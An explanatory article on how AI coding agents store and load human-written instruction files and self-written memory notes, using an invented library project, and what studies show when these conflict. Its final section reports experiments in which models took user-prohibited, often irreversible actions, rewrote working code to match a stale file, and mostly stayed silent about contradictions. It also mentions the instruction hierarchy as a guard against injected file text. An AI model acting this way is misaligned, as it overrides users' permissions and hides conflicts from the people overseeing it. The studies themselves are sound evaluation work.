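# Human-written and agent-written memory in AI coding tools: who controls what the agent remembers

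## What does a coding agent remember between sessions, and who writes it?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and works through programming tasks over many steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, and the agents in the code editors Cursor and Windsurf. When a developer asks in ordinary English for a bug fix, the agent searches the project, changes files, runs the tests and reports back. If the developer starts a new conversation the next morning, nothing from the first conversation carries over to the model unless it was stored as text. People write some of this text as files of standing instructions, and the agent writes the rest as notes for its own later use.

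### Why a new session starts empty

Developers call the software around the model the harness, or scaffold. It runs the agent's loop, supplies its tools, assembles the text that the model receives and enforces permissions. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that their harnesses differed widely. One agent gave the model no tools to call and left the user to steer it through the project, while another defined 37 kinds of action. The harness also handles memory, because the model cannot keep files between sessions by itself.

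*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex exchanges text with the model. The harness gathers text into a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user. When the user replies, the harness sends everything again, including the original request, the commands, their output and the answer.

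All the continuity within a conversation comes from this resending, because the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, do not change while it works. As Bolin described it in January 2026, Codex also keeps its requests stateless, so each one contains the whole conversation. A session (one continuous run of work with the agent) is therefore a growing text, and each new session starts a new one. Codex begins this text with basic instructions for the model, the tool definitions, a description of permissions, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder, followed by the user's first message. Anything the agent learned in an earlier session is missing unless the harness loads it from somewhere. A user can reopen an old conversation, as Claude Code has allowed since April 2025, but this continues the old session and does not carry its contents into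 a new one.

An agent can't keep an unlimited history in a single session, because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at one time. The window covers both input and output and is measured in tokens, which are fragments of words. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code lists a window of one million tokens for the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. But an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in answer to one message, and the output of each stays in the prompt. When a Codex conversation grows past a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. Compaction lets a session continue, but carrying knowledge into the next one requires text that outlasts the session and is short enough to load alongside the new work.

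### Instruction files and agent notes

An instruction file is a text file in which people write standing guidance for the agent. It is usually in the project's folder and is named CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex and copilot-instructions.md for GitHub Copilot. Agent notes are text that the agent writes and stores for its later sessions. They are called auto memory, memories or Copilot Memory, depending on the product. "Memory" here means both instruction files and agent notes.

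An invented project shows the difference. Lendbook is a small web service with which a town library tracks its loans. Its developers keep this AGENTS.md:

```
# Lendbook
Loans and reminders for a town library.
Python, with a PostgreSQL database.

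## Commands
- Install: make setup
- Tests: make test. Run all of them before every commit.

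## Rules
- Indent with 4 spaces.
- Store every date in UTC.
- Do not edit files in migrations/ by hand.
```

After some weeks of work the agent has stored these notes:

```
# Notes: Lendbook
- make test fails if the database is not running.
  Start it with make db first.
- The reminder tests take about six minutes.
  For small changes, pytest tests/loans is enough.
- User shortened two commit messages.
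  Keep messages to one line.
- Wrong due dates in March came from local time in mailer.py.
```

The developers' file mostly sets out what should happen, while the notes mostly record what the agent came across. The notes are useful because they can include facts missing from the file, such as the tests' need for a running database, which nobody on the team had thought to write down. The second note may have originated when a developer in a hurry once told the agent to skip the slow tests, and the agent recorded this as general advice. It conflicts with a rule that requires running all the tests before every commit.

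In practice, the two kinds of memory overlap more than the sample suggests. A file's name shows who is supposed to be responsible for it, but is poor evidence of who wrote it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the undated documentation for Claude Code, describes CLAUDE.md as instructions that "you write", but also recommends the `/init` command, which has the agent study the code and generate a first version of the file. Some teams also ask agents to keep the instruction file up to date.

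### What people put in instruction files

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) describe *Agent READMEs* as the first large study of these files. They started with 8,370 public repositories (project folders with their change histories) on the hosting site GitHub, each with at least five stars and some work contributed by coding agents. They found 2,303 instruction files in 1,925 of these repositories: 922 named CLAUDE.md, 694 named AGENTS.md and 687 named copilot-instructions.md. The median file length was 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for Copilot and 335.5 for Codex.

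To study the content, they drew a random sample of 332 files, with each of the three file names represented in proportion to its share of the full set. Two people independently labelled each file with one or more of 16 categories, agreeing on about 80% of the labels, and a third settled the disagreements. The percentages below are shares of those 332 files, and a file counts towards a category even if it says very little on the subject.

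| Kind of content | Share of files |
| :--- | ---: |
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process, such as rules for commits | 65.1% |
| Building and running the program | 63.0% |
| Overview of the system | 59.0% |
| Maintenance | 44.6% |
| Configuration and environment | 38.9% |
| Documentation and references | 26.8% |
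| Debugging | 25.3% |
| The agent's role and use of other AI tools | 24.1% |
| Deployment and operations | 18.4% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| User interface | 8.7% |
| Project management | 5.4% |

The average file touches about six of the sixteen. Most files, like the Lendbook sample, cover how to run the tests, how to write the code and how the parts fit together. Security appears in about one file in seven, and Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers give their agents few guardrails. That conclusion may be premature, because a team can also enforce security through permissions or automatic checks. To block an action, Anthropic's documentation recommends a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of the model's output. A file with no security section could therefore come from a careless team or from one that doesn't rely on written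 instructions for security. The study also covers only public repositories, and companies with private code may have different habits.

Developers changed between 59% and 67% of these files, depending on the product, in more than one commit (a recorded set of edits). They added more than they removed. The median update to a CLAUDE.md added 57 words, while median deletions were under 15 words for all three products.

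Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also tested whether agents follow the files' instructions in two repositories. In one that used Claude Code, 208 of 342 lines of agent-written code (61%) broke a four-space indentation rule before the developers added the rule to the file, and 939 of 8,516 (11%) broke it afterwards. In the other, which used Copilot, the rate fell from 20% to 8%. Indentation is one of the easiest instructions to follow, and the test covered only two repositories with no comparison group. A better model released in the same months could account for some of the change, and the researchers don't claim to have proved that the rule caused it.

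### How agent notes joined the instruction files

Human-written files came first, and "memory" was initially a name for them. Cognition's *Changelist* (December 2024) announced "Cascade Memories" for Windsurf, whose agent is called Cascade. These memories were rules the user wrote, either for one project or for all projects. Cognition's *Windsurf Wave 1* calls the rules file windsurfrules. (Windsurf's maker was then called Codeium, but its old posts now carry the name Cognition.) Cursor had a similar file, .cursorrules. Claude Code's changelog used the word in the same way. By 2 April 2025, a user could "add to Memory" by starting a message with #. The shortcut may be somewhat older, because the changelog gives many of its earliest entries that same date.

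Each product read its own file, so a team that used several products had to maintain several files. AGENTS.md offers a common name, modeled on the README file that introduces a project to human readers. Its launch date is hard to determine, but the 694 copies in the *Agent READMEs* collection indicate that it was in wide use by 2025. It has not replaced the other files. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and not AGENTS.md, but a team that wants one text for both can import AGENTS.md into CLAUDE.md or make CLAUDE.md a link to AGENTS.md.

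Windsurf introduced agent-written notes on 17 January 2025. Cognition's *Windsurf Wave 2* (2025) announced "automated Memories", which would let Cascade identify patterns in how a user wanted work done and save them. According to the post, the team had called the earlier rules "Memories" because it already expected to automate them. It thought telling the agent how to work was good, but having it learn from watching would be better. Cognition's changelist for that January (2025) labelled the feature a beta. The announcement promised that users could inspect and edit what the agent had saved, but Windsurf's changelog lists editing generated memories as new on 2 April 2025.

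Cursor followed with version 1.0, also in 2025. Its undated release note, *Bugbot, Background Agent access to everyone, and one-click MCP install*, announced Memories, a beta feature that users had to turn on. Memories let the editor keep facts from conversations and stored them separately for each project and individual.

Three more products added memory between January and April 2026. GitHub released Copilot Memory as a public preview for all paid plans on 15 January. Its memories belong to a repository, and the different parts of Copilot share them, so a code review can use something the coding agent learned earlier. Anthropic's changelog for 5 February includes the line "Claude now automatically records and recalls memories as it works". According to the documentation, however, auto memory requires version 2.1.59, which came out later that month. The release notes for that version, reproduced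 in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.59*, announce automatic saving again, so the feature probably reached users in stages. On 16 April, OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced a preview of memory that would hold personal preferences, corrections and "information that took time to gather". Business customers and users in the EU and the UK had to wait for it.

Toolmakers argue that notes written by the agent save people the trouble of writing them. The Decoder's *Claude Code now remembers your fixes, your preferences, and your project quirks* points out that before auto memory, Claude Code users had to write these notes themselves or run `/init`. OpenAI went further and claimed that memory brings future tasks to a quality that used to require extensive custom instructions, but its announcement includes no measurements to support this.

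The three products of 2026 also started with different defaults. Claude Code takes notes unless someone turns the feature off. Copilot Memory was off until the user or an organisation's policy settings turned it on, and Codex's memory is off until the user turns it on. A developer who never opened a settings page could therefore have a growing set of notes in Claude Code and none in Codex.

### Four questions of control

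Anyone with permission to commit to Lendbook can change its AGENTS.md, and so can the agent, because it can edit files. The model usually writes the notes, although The Decoder reports that Claude Code's users can also ask it to save a particular thing. Users influence the notes without choosing the wording, since the model may turn a passing correction into a lasting statement in a form the user never saw.

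A change to AGENTS.md goes through version control, the record of every edit to the project, where a colleague can read it and object. The agent's notes don't by default, and how many people could review them depends on where a product keeps them. Cursor's first version stored notes separately for each developer, so a team could not count on colleagues to catch a mistake in them. Copilot attaches notes to the repository, where the repository's owners can read them. It also compares a note with the current code before using it. This check could catch a command that no longer exists, but it is less clear how it would catch the advice to skip Lendbook's slow tests, which describes the code correctly but is wrong about what the team wants.

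Who can delete a memory depends on the tool and on who controls the file. The Lendbook team can remove a line from its own file with an ordinary commit. Developers may not be able to remove an employer's file, because Claude Code lets an organisation install a CLAUDE.md on its staff's machines that individual settings cannot exclude. Repository owners can delete Copilot Memory's entries, according to its announcement, and the product itself discards memories after 28 days, whether they are true or false.

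The team's instructions and the agent's memories can conflict, as they do over Lendbook's tests. OpenAI's *Memories*, the documentation for Codex, advises teams to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md or other checked-in documents and to treat memories as a "helpful local recall layer", but following this advice does not guarantee which text the model will follow. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads both kinds of text at the start of every conversation, and the model treats both as context, with nothing to enforce either. An agent about to commit a small change to Lendbook would therefore have both the team's rule and its own shortcut in its context.

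## How does an agent write its own notes and read them back?

A developer's advice to skip Lendbook's slow tests can conflict with the team's rule only if it carries over to a later session. For that to happen, something has to trigger a note, a model has to write it, the harness has to store it, and the later session has to load it. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of the July 2026 versions of eleven coding agents. Seven compact long conversations in much the same way, but the agents' designs for lasting memory differ more, mainly in who writes a memory and who reviews it.

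The study doesn't cover GitHub Copilot, and its account of Claude Code relies on a snapshot of the source code that circulated outside Anthropic. Anthropic's own documentation is a better guide to Claude Code.

### Claude Code takes notes during the session

In Claude Code, the model that does the programming also writes the notes. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, the model saves a note when it judges that the information would be useful in a future conversation, so some sessions produce no notes. When it saves something, the interface shows a short message such as "Saved 2 memories".

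Each note belongs to one of four types. A `user` note covers the user's role, expertise and working preferences. A `feedback` note records a correction or an approach the user confirmed. A `project` note records ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that the code and its history don't show. A `reference` note records where to find outside information, such as a list of open bugs. The model doesn't save anything already in CLAUDE.md or anything it can work out from the code, including the architecture, file paths and bug fixes.

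These criteria used to be broader. In June 2026, Anthropic still listed build commands, debugging insights and architecture notes among the things Claude Code would save. Anthropic doesn't explain the change on its page, but a likely reason is that the agent can reread the code, whereas a note about the code goes out of date when the code changes.

Under the November criteria, Claude Code would probably keep only two of Lendbook's four notes. It should skip the note about wrong due dates, which records a bug fix. It might also skip the note about starting the database, because the project's build file shows how to do that, unless a developer asked for it to be saved. In one of Anthropic's examples of such a request, a developer asks the model to remember that the tests need a local Redis database. The notes about short commit messages and slow tests both come from a developer's behaviour,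 so they count as feedback. Claude Code would therefore keep the advice that conflicts with AGENTS.md and might drop a fact that every developer on the project could use. The rule to skip anything already in CLAUDE.md prevents repeated notes but not contradictory ones.

Claude Code stores the notes as plain text in a folder under the user's home directory, with one folder per repository. It does not copy them to other machines or to the cloud, so two Lendbook developers would build up different sets of notes, and so would one developer using both a laptop and a desktop.

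The folder contains an index called MEMORY.md and a separate topic file for each memory. A simplified, invented version for Lendbook might look like this:

```
MEMORY.md
- feedback_testing.md: which tests to run for small changes
- feedback_commits.md: length of commit messages

feedback_testing.md
---
type: feedback
modified: 2026-11-12T09:41:00Z
---
The reminder tests take about six minutes.
For small changes, pytest tests/loans is enough.
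```

At the start of every session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or the first 25KB of the index, whichever is shorter. An index whose lines average more than about 125 characters reaches the size limit first. The topic files stay on disk until the model opens them with its ordinary file tools. In the example, a new session would start with the index line about which tests to run, but not the advice itself. The model has to decide from that line whether to open the file, so a vague description could leave a useful note unread.

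The harness measures the index each time the model writes to it. If the index is near a limit, the harness prompts the model to shorten it by merging or dropping old entries and moving detail into topic files. If the index is over a limit, the harness still saves it but returns an error with an instruction to rewrite it. Until the model does, later sessions load only the part before the cut-off, so a developer who opens the folder could find an index entry that no recent session has loaded.

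Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md in full at launch if it is no larger than 4 MiB, more than 160 times the limit for the index, although Anthropic advises keeping it under 200 lines. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md directly in a project that has no CLAUDE.md, so Lendbook no longer needs the workaround that the June documentation recommended.

In Claude Code, the main agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. Most subagents start without the main conversation's notes, so if Lendbook's agent sent one to run the tests, it could run into the missing database again. The exception is a fork, which inherits the main conversation. A subagent can also keep its own notes in a separate folder if someone turns that on.

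Claude Code's notes stay until the user or the model edits or deletes them. By default, Claude Code deletes the transcripts of the conversations behind those notes after 30 days, according to *Memory & Context*, an unofficial reference to the product's settings from May 2026. Anthropic's documentation confirms that this clean-up does not delete memory files. Someone who finds the slow-test advice six months later would probably have no transcript to show whether the developer meant it for one busy afternoon or for good.

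The `modified` date records when the model last wrote the file, and Anthropic presents it as a sign of how current a fact is. It offers some help, but rewording an old note would presumably update the date even if nobody had checked that the note was still true.

Claude Code may also consolidate its notes between sessions. *Memory & Context* lists a setting, `autoDreamEnabled`, that turns on periodic background consolidation. Anthropic's page on memory doesn't mention the setting, so it is unclear how many users have it or what it does to their notes.

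### Codex writes its notes afterwards

Codex takes notes in a background process, separately from its main work. The process reads the records of earlier sessions, which OpenAI calls rollouts, and extracts what might be useful later. OpenAI describes it in a README that accompanies the source code (version of 27 April 2026).

When the user starts a new session, Codex first looks for earlier interactive sessions that are recent enough and have been idle long enough that the work is unlikely to resume. *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack*, a June post on Vaughan's independent blog about Codex (Vaughan, 2026), shows a sample configuration that waits six hours and processes up to 16 sessions each time Codex starts. Codex can also postpone this processing if the user is close to a usage limit, according to OpenAI's June 2026 user documentation.

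Codex's notes can therefore arrive late. Suppose a Lendbook developer finishes at six in the evening and opens Codex again at nine the next morning. The old session has been idle for 15 hours, so Codex starts processing it in the background while the new session runs. The morning session would probably start without the notes, but one that afternoon could have them. In Claude Code, by contrast, a note is on disk as soon as the model writes it.

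In the extraction phase, Codex filters each session's record and sends it to a model, which returns a detailed memory and a short summary. The model can return nothing if the session contained nothing useful. Codex then removes secrets, such as passwords, from the model's output and stores the result in a local database. OpenAI still advises users not to store secrets in memories and to review the files before sharing them.

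It is not entirely clear which model does the extraction. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Memories*, says it was a small model, gpt-5.4-mini, as of May. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, a help page for an optional feature that builds memories from the user's screen, indicates that memories use the user's default Codex model unless the user configures another. Both could be right, because Codex has separate settings for extraction and consolidation, and OpenAI's page refers to the one for consolidation.

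Consolidation then combines the results from many sessions:

1. Codex takes a lock on the memory folder so that only one consolidation can change it at a time.
2. It selects a limited number of extracted memories. It ignores any that have gone unused for too long and ranks the others by how often Codex has used them, then by date.
3. It copies the selected memories into the folder, along with a summary of each session they came from, and deletes the summaries of sessions that no longer qualify.
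4. It compares the folder with the version from the last successful consolidation. If nothing has changed, the process ends without running a model.
5. If something has changed, it starts a consolidation agent, gives it the list of differences and has it update the lasting notes.
6. When the agent succeeds, Codex saves the result as the baseline for the next comparison.

Barbaste and colleagues describe Codex as the first system in their collection in which an agent, rather than ordinary code, maintains long-term memory. The consolidation agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can write only to local files and has no network access. It can't delegate work to other agents, and it doesn't ask the user for approval. The sandbox limits the damage the agent can do to the rest of the computer, but it can't prevent the agent from merging two notes badly or turning a one-off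 remark into a general rule.

Codex uses git, the version control software, to make the comparison in step 4, but this may not give the user a history of the notes. After each successful run, Codex deletes its file of differences and then resets the baseline, so that deleted text doesn't stay in the repository. This protects the user's privacy if a note contained something sensitive, but it could also make it hard to find out when a statement first appeared or what it replaced.

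According to a reposted copy of the consolidation agent's prompt, *Memory Writing Agent*, the notes should help later agents understand the user without repeated instructions, solve similar tasks with fewer tool calls, reuse workflows that have worked and avoid known problems. Lendbook's slow-test shortcut fits the goal of fewer tool calls well. Under the same prompt, the notes should also include reusable "verification checklists". That might lead the agent to keep the team's full test run instead, but only if it recognises that the shortcut conflicts with it.

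The resulting files include `MEMORY.md`, which contains the merged notes, and `memory_summary.md`. According to the prompt, the summary is always loaded and the folder supports "progressive disclosure", in which an agent starts with a little information and opens more detailed files when it needs them. The basic idea is the same as in Claude Code, but Codex consolidates notes globally, so its notes from Lendbook go into the same folder as those from the user's other projects.

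Codex stores its memories on the user's machine, under `~/.codex/memories/`. The text reaches OpenAI when Codex calls a model to extract or consolidate it, but *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's servers receive no other copy. Vaughan also reports that, as of June, a Codex task opened from the ChatGPT sidebar had access to ChatGPT's cloud memory, while Codex in the terminal relied on the local folder.

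Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex also tracks which memories the model cites and ranks memories by use, which affects what the next consolidation includes. This is a sensible way to clear out trivia, but frequent use is weak evidence that a note is right. Advice about small changes would come up almost every day at Lendbook, so the slow-test shortcut could rank above a correct warning that matters once a year.

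The default limit for an unused memory is 30 days, according to Vaughan's August 2026 post *The Memory Architecture Playbook*. Vaughan objects that this limit treats all memories alike. Its effect is also limited, because it applies to the extracted memories that go into consolidation and not to the merged notes. When an old memory drops out, the consolidation agent receives a list of differences that includes the deletion, and the agent has to remove the matching statement from `MEMORY.md`. If it misses the connection, the statement stays.

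### Copilot checks its notes against the code

GitHub Copilot stores each fact with citations to the code that supports it, and an agent checks those citations before using the fact. GitHub chose to start with this simpler design after considering a background service that would merge duplicates, resolve conflicts and delete old memories. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, an engineering post from January 2026, gives two reasons. The service would be complex and expensive at GitHub's scale, and agents would still have to reconcile the notes with changes in the code when they read them.

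The agent writes a memory while it is working, by calling a tool for that purpose when it finds something likely to matter in future tasks. GitHub's example comes from a code review in which three files contained the same version number. The review agent stored the fact that the numbers must match, along with the file and line for each one and the reason it mattered. For Lendbook's database, a memory in the same format might look like this:

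```
{
  subject: "Test database",
  fact: "Tests need a running database. Start it with make db.",
  citations: ["Makefile:14", "tests/conftest.py:8"],
  reason: "Without the database, make test fails."
}
```

As GitHub described it in January, when a new session starts, Copilot retrieves the most recent memories for the repository and adds them to the prompt. The prompt includes instructions for the agent to check the cited lines before it applies a memory. If the code contradicts the memory or a cited location doesn't exist, the agent is encouraged to store a corrected version. If the memory is right and useful, the agent should store it again, which refreshes its date.

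The check uses the agent's current branch. A branch is a separate line of development, so a statement can be true on one branch and false on another. Copilot can also learn from a pull request (a proposed set of changes to the project) that its author closed without merging. Suppose a Lendbook developer proposed renaming `make db` to `make services` and then dropped the idea. Copilot might have stored the new name, but an agent on the main branch would look at the build file and find no `make services` command.

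By June 2026, GitHub promised in its documentation that Copilot uses only validated facts. That is a strong claim, because a model does the validating. Ordinary software could confirm that line 14 of a file exists, but deciding whether that line supports an English sentence takes judgement, and in the January design the agent is prompted to make that judgement itself. How reliable the check is therefore depends on how consistently the model follows the prompt and how well it reads the code.

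GitHub tested the check by planting false memories in repositories. These contradicted the code, and their citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent places. According to GitHub, the agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the memories in all the test cases. The post doesn't give the number of cases. The test used errors that the check was designed to catch. A memory with accurate citations but a bad conclusion would be harder to catch.

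Lendbook's slow-test advice is such a case, because its citations could point to tests that really are slow. To reject the advice, an agent would also need to read the rule in AGENTS.md, and the check GitHub describes doesn't require that.

The January post covers only facts about a repository. By June, Copilot also stored preferences for individual users. A preference applies to one user's work across all repositories, and its citations may quote that user directly. Copilot can't check a preference against the code, so it uses its "best judgment" to decide whether the preference still applies. Copilot's code reviews don't use preferences.

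The agent's choice between storing a fact and storing a preference could therefore have large effects. If it stored short commit messages as one developer's preference, nobody else at Lendbook would notice, but if it stored them as a repository convention, the note would reach every colleague who uses Copilot Memory on the project.

Copilot's 28-day limit applies only to facts and preferences that go unused. According to GitHub's June documentation, the timer "may reset" when Copilot successfully validates and uses an entry, so a memory in regular use can last indefinitely. A true fact about a rare task, such as closing the library's accounts at the end of the year, could expire before anyone needed it. The slow-test advice would come up far more often, so it could stay as long as it kept passing validation.

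### Gemini CLI, Hermes and OpenHands

Barbaste and colleagues found that by July 2026 Google had removed the dedicated tool for saving memories from Gemini CLI, its terminal agent. The model now uses its ordinary editing tools to write to a private index for each project or to the instruction file GEMINI.md. A separate subagent reads the transcripts of finished sessions and places proposed changes in an inbox for the user to review and apply. Barbaste and colleagues call this design "human-gated" and found nothing else like it among the eleven systems. But the review seems to cover only what the subagent extracts, because notes that the working model writes directly don't go through the inbox.

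Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, limits memory by size. It has one file for notes, of up to 2,200 characters, and one about the user, of up to 1,375. Together they hold about a seventh as much as Claude Code's index. The Lendbook sample would fit into the notes file six or seven times, so after a few months of work the model would have to delete or shorten old notes to add new ones.

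Hermes loads both files at the start of a session and keeps that copy unchanged until the session ends. If the model writes a note during the session, the new text goes to disk but not into the current prompt. Keeping the copy unchanged saves computation, because a model provider can reuse its earlier processing of a prompt as long as the beginning stays the same. Older conversations remain available through a text search that doesn't require a model.

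OpenHands, another open-source agent, prompts its model to save lasting facts in AGENTS.md instead of a separate notebook. At Lendbook, this would put the slow-test advice in the same file as the rule to run every test, and the wording might not show which line came from the team. But colleagues could review the edit like any other change to the file, which they could not do with a note in Claude Code's or Codex's private folder.

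### The designs compared

Barbaste and colleagues group Claude Code with OpenHands because in both tools the model writes directly to text files. The two differ greatly in terms of control, however, because OpenHands writes to a file that the team shares, while Claude Code writes to a folder that only one developer is likely to open.

The eleven systems mostly load files, let the model open more of them, or search for words. None relies mainly on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software search for text with a similar meaning. This keeps the notes readable to people, but whether an agent finds a note can depend on the wording of the note or its index entry.

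The table describes each product according to the latest evidence in the documentation and studies. Dashes mark points left unresolved in Barbaste and colleagues' account of memory.

| Product and date | Trigger | Writer | Storage | Loaded at the start | Expiry |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | The model's choice during work, or a user's request | The working model | A folder for each repository on the user's machine | First 200 lines or 25KB of the index | None |
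| Codex, April to August 2026 | A new session, once earlier ones have been idle long enough | An extraction model, then a consolidation agent | A local database and one folder for all projects | A summary file | 30 days without use for extracted memories; no timer for merged notes |
| GitHub Copilot, January to June 2026 | The agent's choice during work | The working agent | With the repository for facts, with the user for preferences | The most recent facts about the repository | 28 days without use |
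| Gemini CLI, July 2026 | The model's choice during work, or the end of a session | The working model or an extraction subagent | GEMINI.md, a private index and an inbox for proposed changes | – | – |
| Hermes, July 2026 | The model's choice during work | The working model | Two text files | Up to 2,200 and 1,375 characters | – |
| OpenHands, July 2026 | The model's choice, following a standing prompt | The working model | AGENTS.md | – | – |

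## What happens when the agent's notes contradict the human's instructions?

When the context contains both Lendbook's rule about tests and the agent's note about skipping the slow ones, the model has to reconcile them. Instruction files can also conflict with each other, because a developer often has several in effect at once.

### How the harness combines instruction files

In June 2026, Anthropic listed four levels of CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads in this order:

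1. The organisation's file, which an IT department installs on staff machines.
2. The user's file, with one person's preferences for all projects.
3. The project's file, which the team shares through version control.
4. A local file, CLAUDE.local.md, with one person's preferences for one project.

Folders inside a project can have their own instruction files. Claude Code loads the instruction files in the folder where the user starts it and in every folder above that one, outermost first. It loads one from a lower folder only when the model works with something in that folder.

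Claude Code joins all this text together, and a later file does not cancel an earlier one. If the user's file specifies tabs and the project's file specifies spaces, both lines stay in the context. In June, Anthropic wrote in its documentation that loading personal rules before project rules gave the project rules "higher priority". By November, it had replaced this with a statement that neither set overrides the other and the model may follow either. Anthropic also warns that the model "may pick one arbitrarily" when two instructions contradict each other. If later text did take priority, the employer's rules would rank lowest, because they load first.

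Codex combines files in much the same way, but its documentation describes the result differently. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* (as of May 2026), Codex reads a global file and then at most one file per folder, from the project's root down to the current folder. OpenAI says that closer files "override" earlier guidance because they appear later in the prompt. But the earlier text remains in the prompt, and Barbaste and colleagues conclude from the source code that this precedence "holds only by position". Codex also stops adding files once the combined text reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default. Since it starts at the root, a long file there could leave no room for the closest files, which are supposed to take precedence.

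In a few cases, one file does replace another. A file named AGENTS.override.md makes Codex skip the AGENTS.md in the same folder. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if there is no CLAUDE.md, and a private CLAUDE.local.md counts as one. If a Lendbook developer added a CLAUDE.local.md with a line about test data, Claude Code would skip the team's entire AGENTS.md on that machine, including the rule about tests. A setting can make Claude Code read both files.

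### No documented rule ranks the files above the notes

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a rule that instruction files outrank the agent's notes. Anthropic's page covers conflicts among instruction files but doesn't rank CLAUDE.md against auto memory. OpenAI's *Customization*, a guide from June 2026, calls AGENTS.md and memories "complementary, not competing" but doesn't specify which takes precedence when they conflict. The documentation for Copilot, Cursor and Gemini CLI may differ.

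The way the text reaches the model may still create an unofficial ranking. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) points out that developers train models to give instructions from the system and the user priority over the output of tools. This "instruction hierarchy" is meant to stop text in a web page or a file from taking over the agent. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md in a user message, with a preamble that tells the model to follow it exactly. The body of a note reaches the model only when it opens the topic file with a file tool, so it arrives as tool output. By this reasoning, CLAUDE.md should usually take priority over the body of a note. The same reasoning doesn't cover the index, which the harness loads at the start, and one line of the index may be enough for the model to act on.

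A fixed ranking would also cause problems. Pandey (2026) argues in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* that an agent that always put official procedures above its memory would be too rigid to respect a user's workarounds and preferences, while one that always put its memory first could break deployments because the user once did things differently. For example, a Lendbook developer might tell the agent never to change the live database without asking, and the agent might save this in its notes. If the project's file called for automatic changes, a rule that files always outrank notes would remove that protection. For most conflicts over commands and style, though, the case for following the shared file seems stronger to the extent that a colleague has reviewed it.

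### Experiments on conflicting instructions

No published experiment seems to have tested what happens when a coding product's own notes contradict its instruction file. The closest is Pandey's, in which a stored memory about the user contradicts a skill, a file of instructions for a particular kind of task. Pandey wrote 52 scenarios, each with one contradiction and a neutral request such as "Initiate the deployment process." In one, the memory records that the user deploys to an old server address, and the skill requires a new one. A program then checks which address the model used.

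Pandey ran each scenario three times on each of three open-weight models, under three conditions. The baseline put the memory after the skill, closer to the request. The second condition reversed that order, and the third kept the baseline order but added a directive that the skill takes "absolute and total precedence". Of 1,404 planned runs, 1,383 finished. The table gives the share of decided runs in which the model followed the skill rather than the memory, first in the baseline and then with the directive.

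| Model | Facts | Format | Procedure | Permission |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% → 41% | 39% → 65% | 48% → 36% | 77% → 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% → 87% | 32% → 83% | 84% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88% → 100% | 87% → 97% | 94% → 100% | 28% → 90% |

Neither the skill nor the memory prevailed in every case. The two stronger models mostly followed the skill on facts and procedures, even though the memory was closer to the request. The directive made those two models more reliable, but not fully, and it failed for facts and procedures on the smallest model.

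The results in the permission column are the most worrying. In these scenarios, the skill required an action, often an irreversible one, that the user's memory prohibited. GPT-OSS-20B complied with the prohibition in 72% of baseline runs, but it took the prohibited action in 90% of runs with the directive, which didn't mention safety or permissions.

Moving the skill closer to the request also raised its share in all six combinations of model and conflict that Pandey tested for facts and procedures. If each share had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all six moving the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. That calculation generously treats the six as independent, although each model supplies two of them and all the models faced the same scenarios. For format conflicts, the skill's share fell for the two Llama models, and Pandey has no explanation.

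In 89% of all runs, the model disclosed nothing about the contradiction. The figures for silence look more like upper bounds than the lower bounds Pandey calls them, because the scoring rule searches for certain words and would count an unusually phrased disclosure as silence. Most of the silent runs also ended in a tool call with no text. A coding agent normally writes a reply after its tool calls, where it could mention the conflict.

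Xu and Wu tested actual coding products, though on a different conflict. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and the existing code used another. For example, one file asked for messages through `print` while the code used a logging library. They had Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) each add a feature to every project, twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file and twice without it. They switched off Claude Code's auto memory for all 320 runs.

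Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the out-of-date file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. Codex pointed it out in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

The extra sentence told the agent to follow the existing code when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. With it, 91.4% of choices followed the code, both agents reported the conflicts they found in every run, and all the tests passed. Both tools place the user's file before the project's file, so a clear rule about conflicts prevailed from the earlier position. Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to the instruction hierarchy. Their results fit that explanation, but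 they didn't test it more directly by delivering the same text through both channels. They also didn't try a similar sentence about the agent's notes, which might well work.

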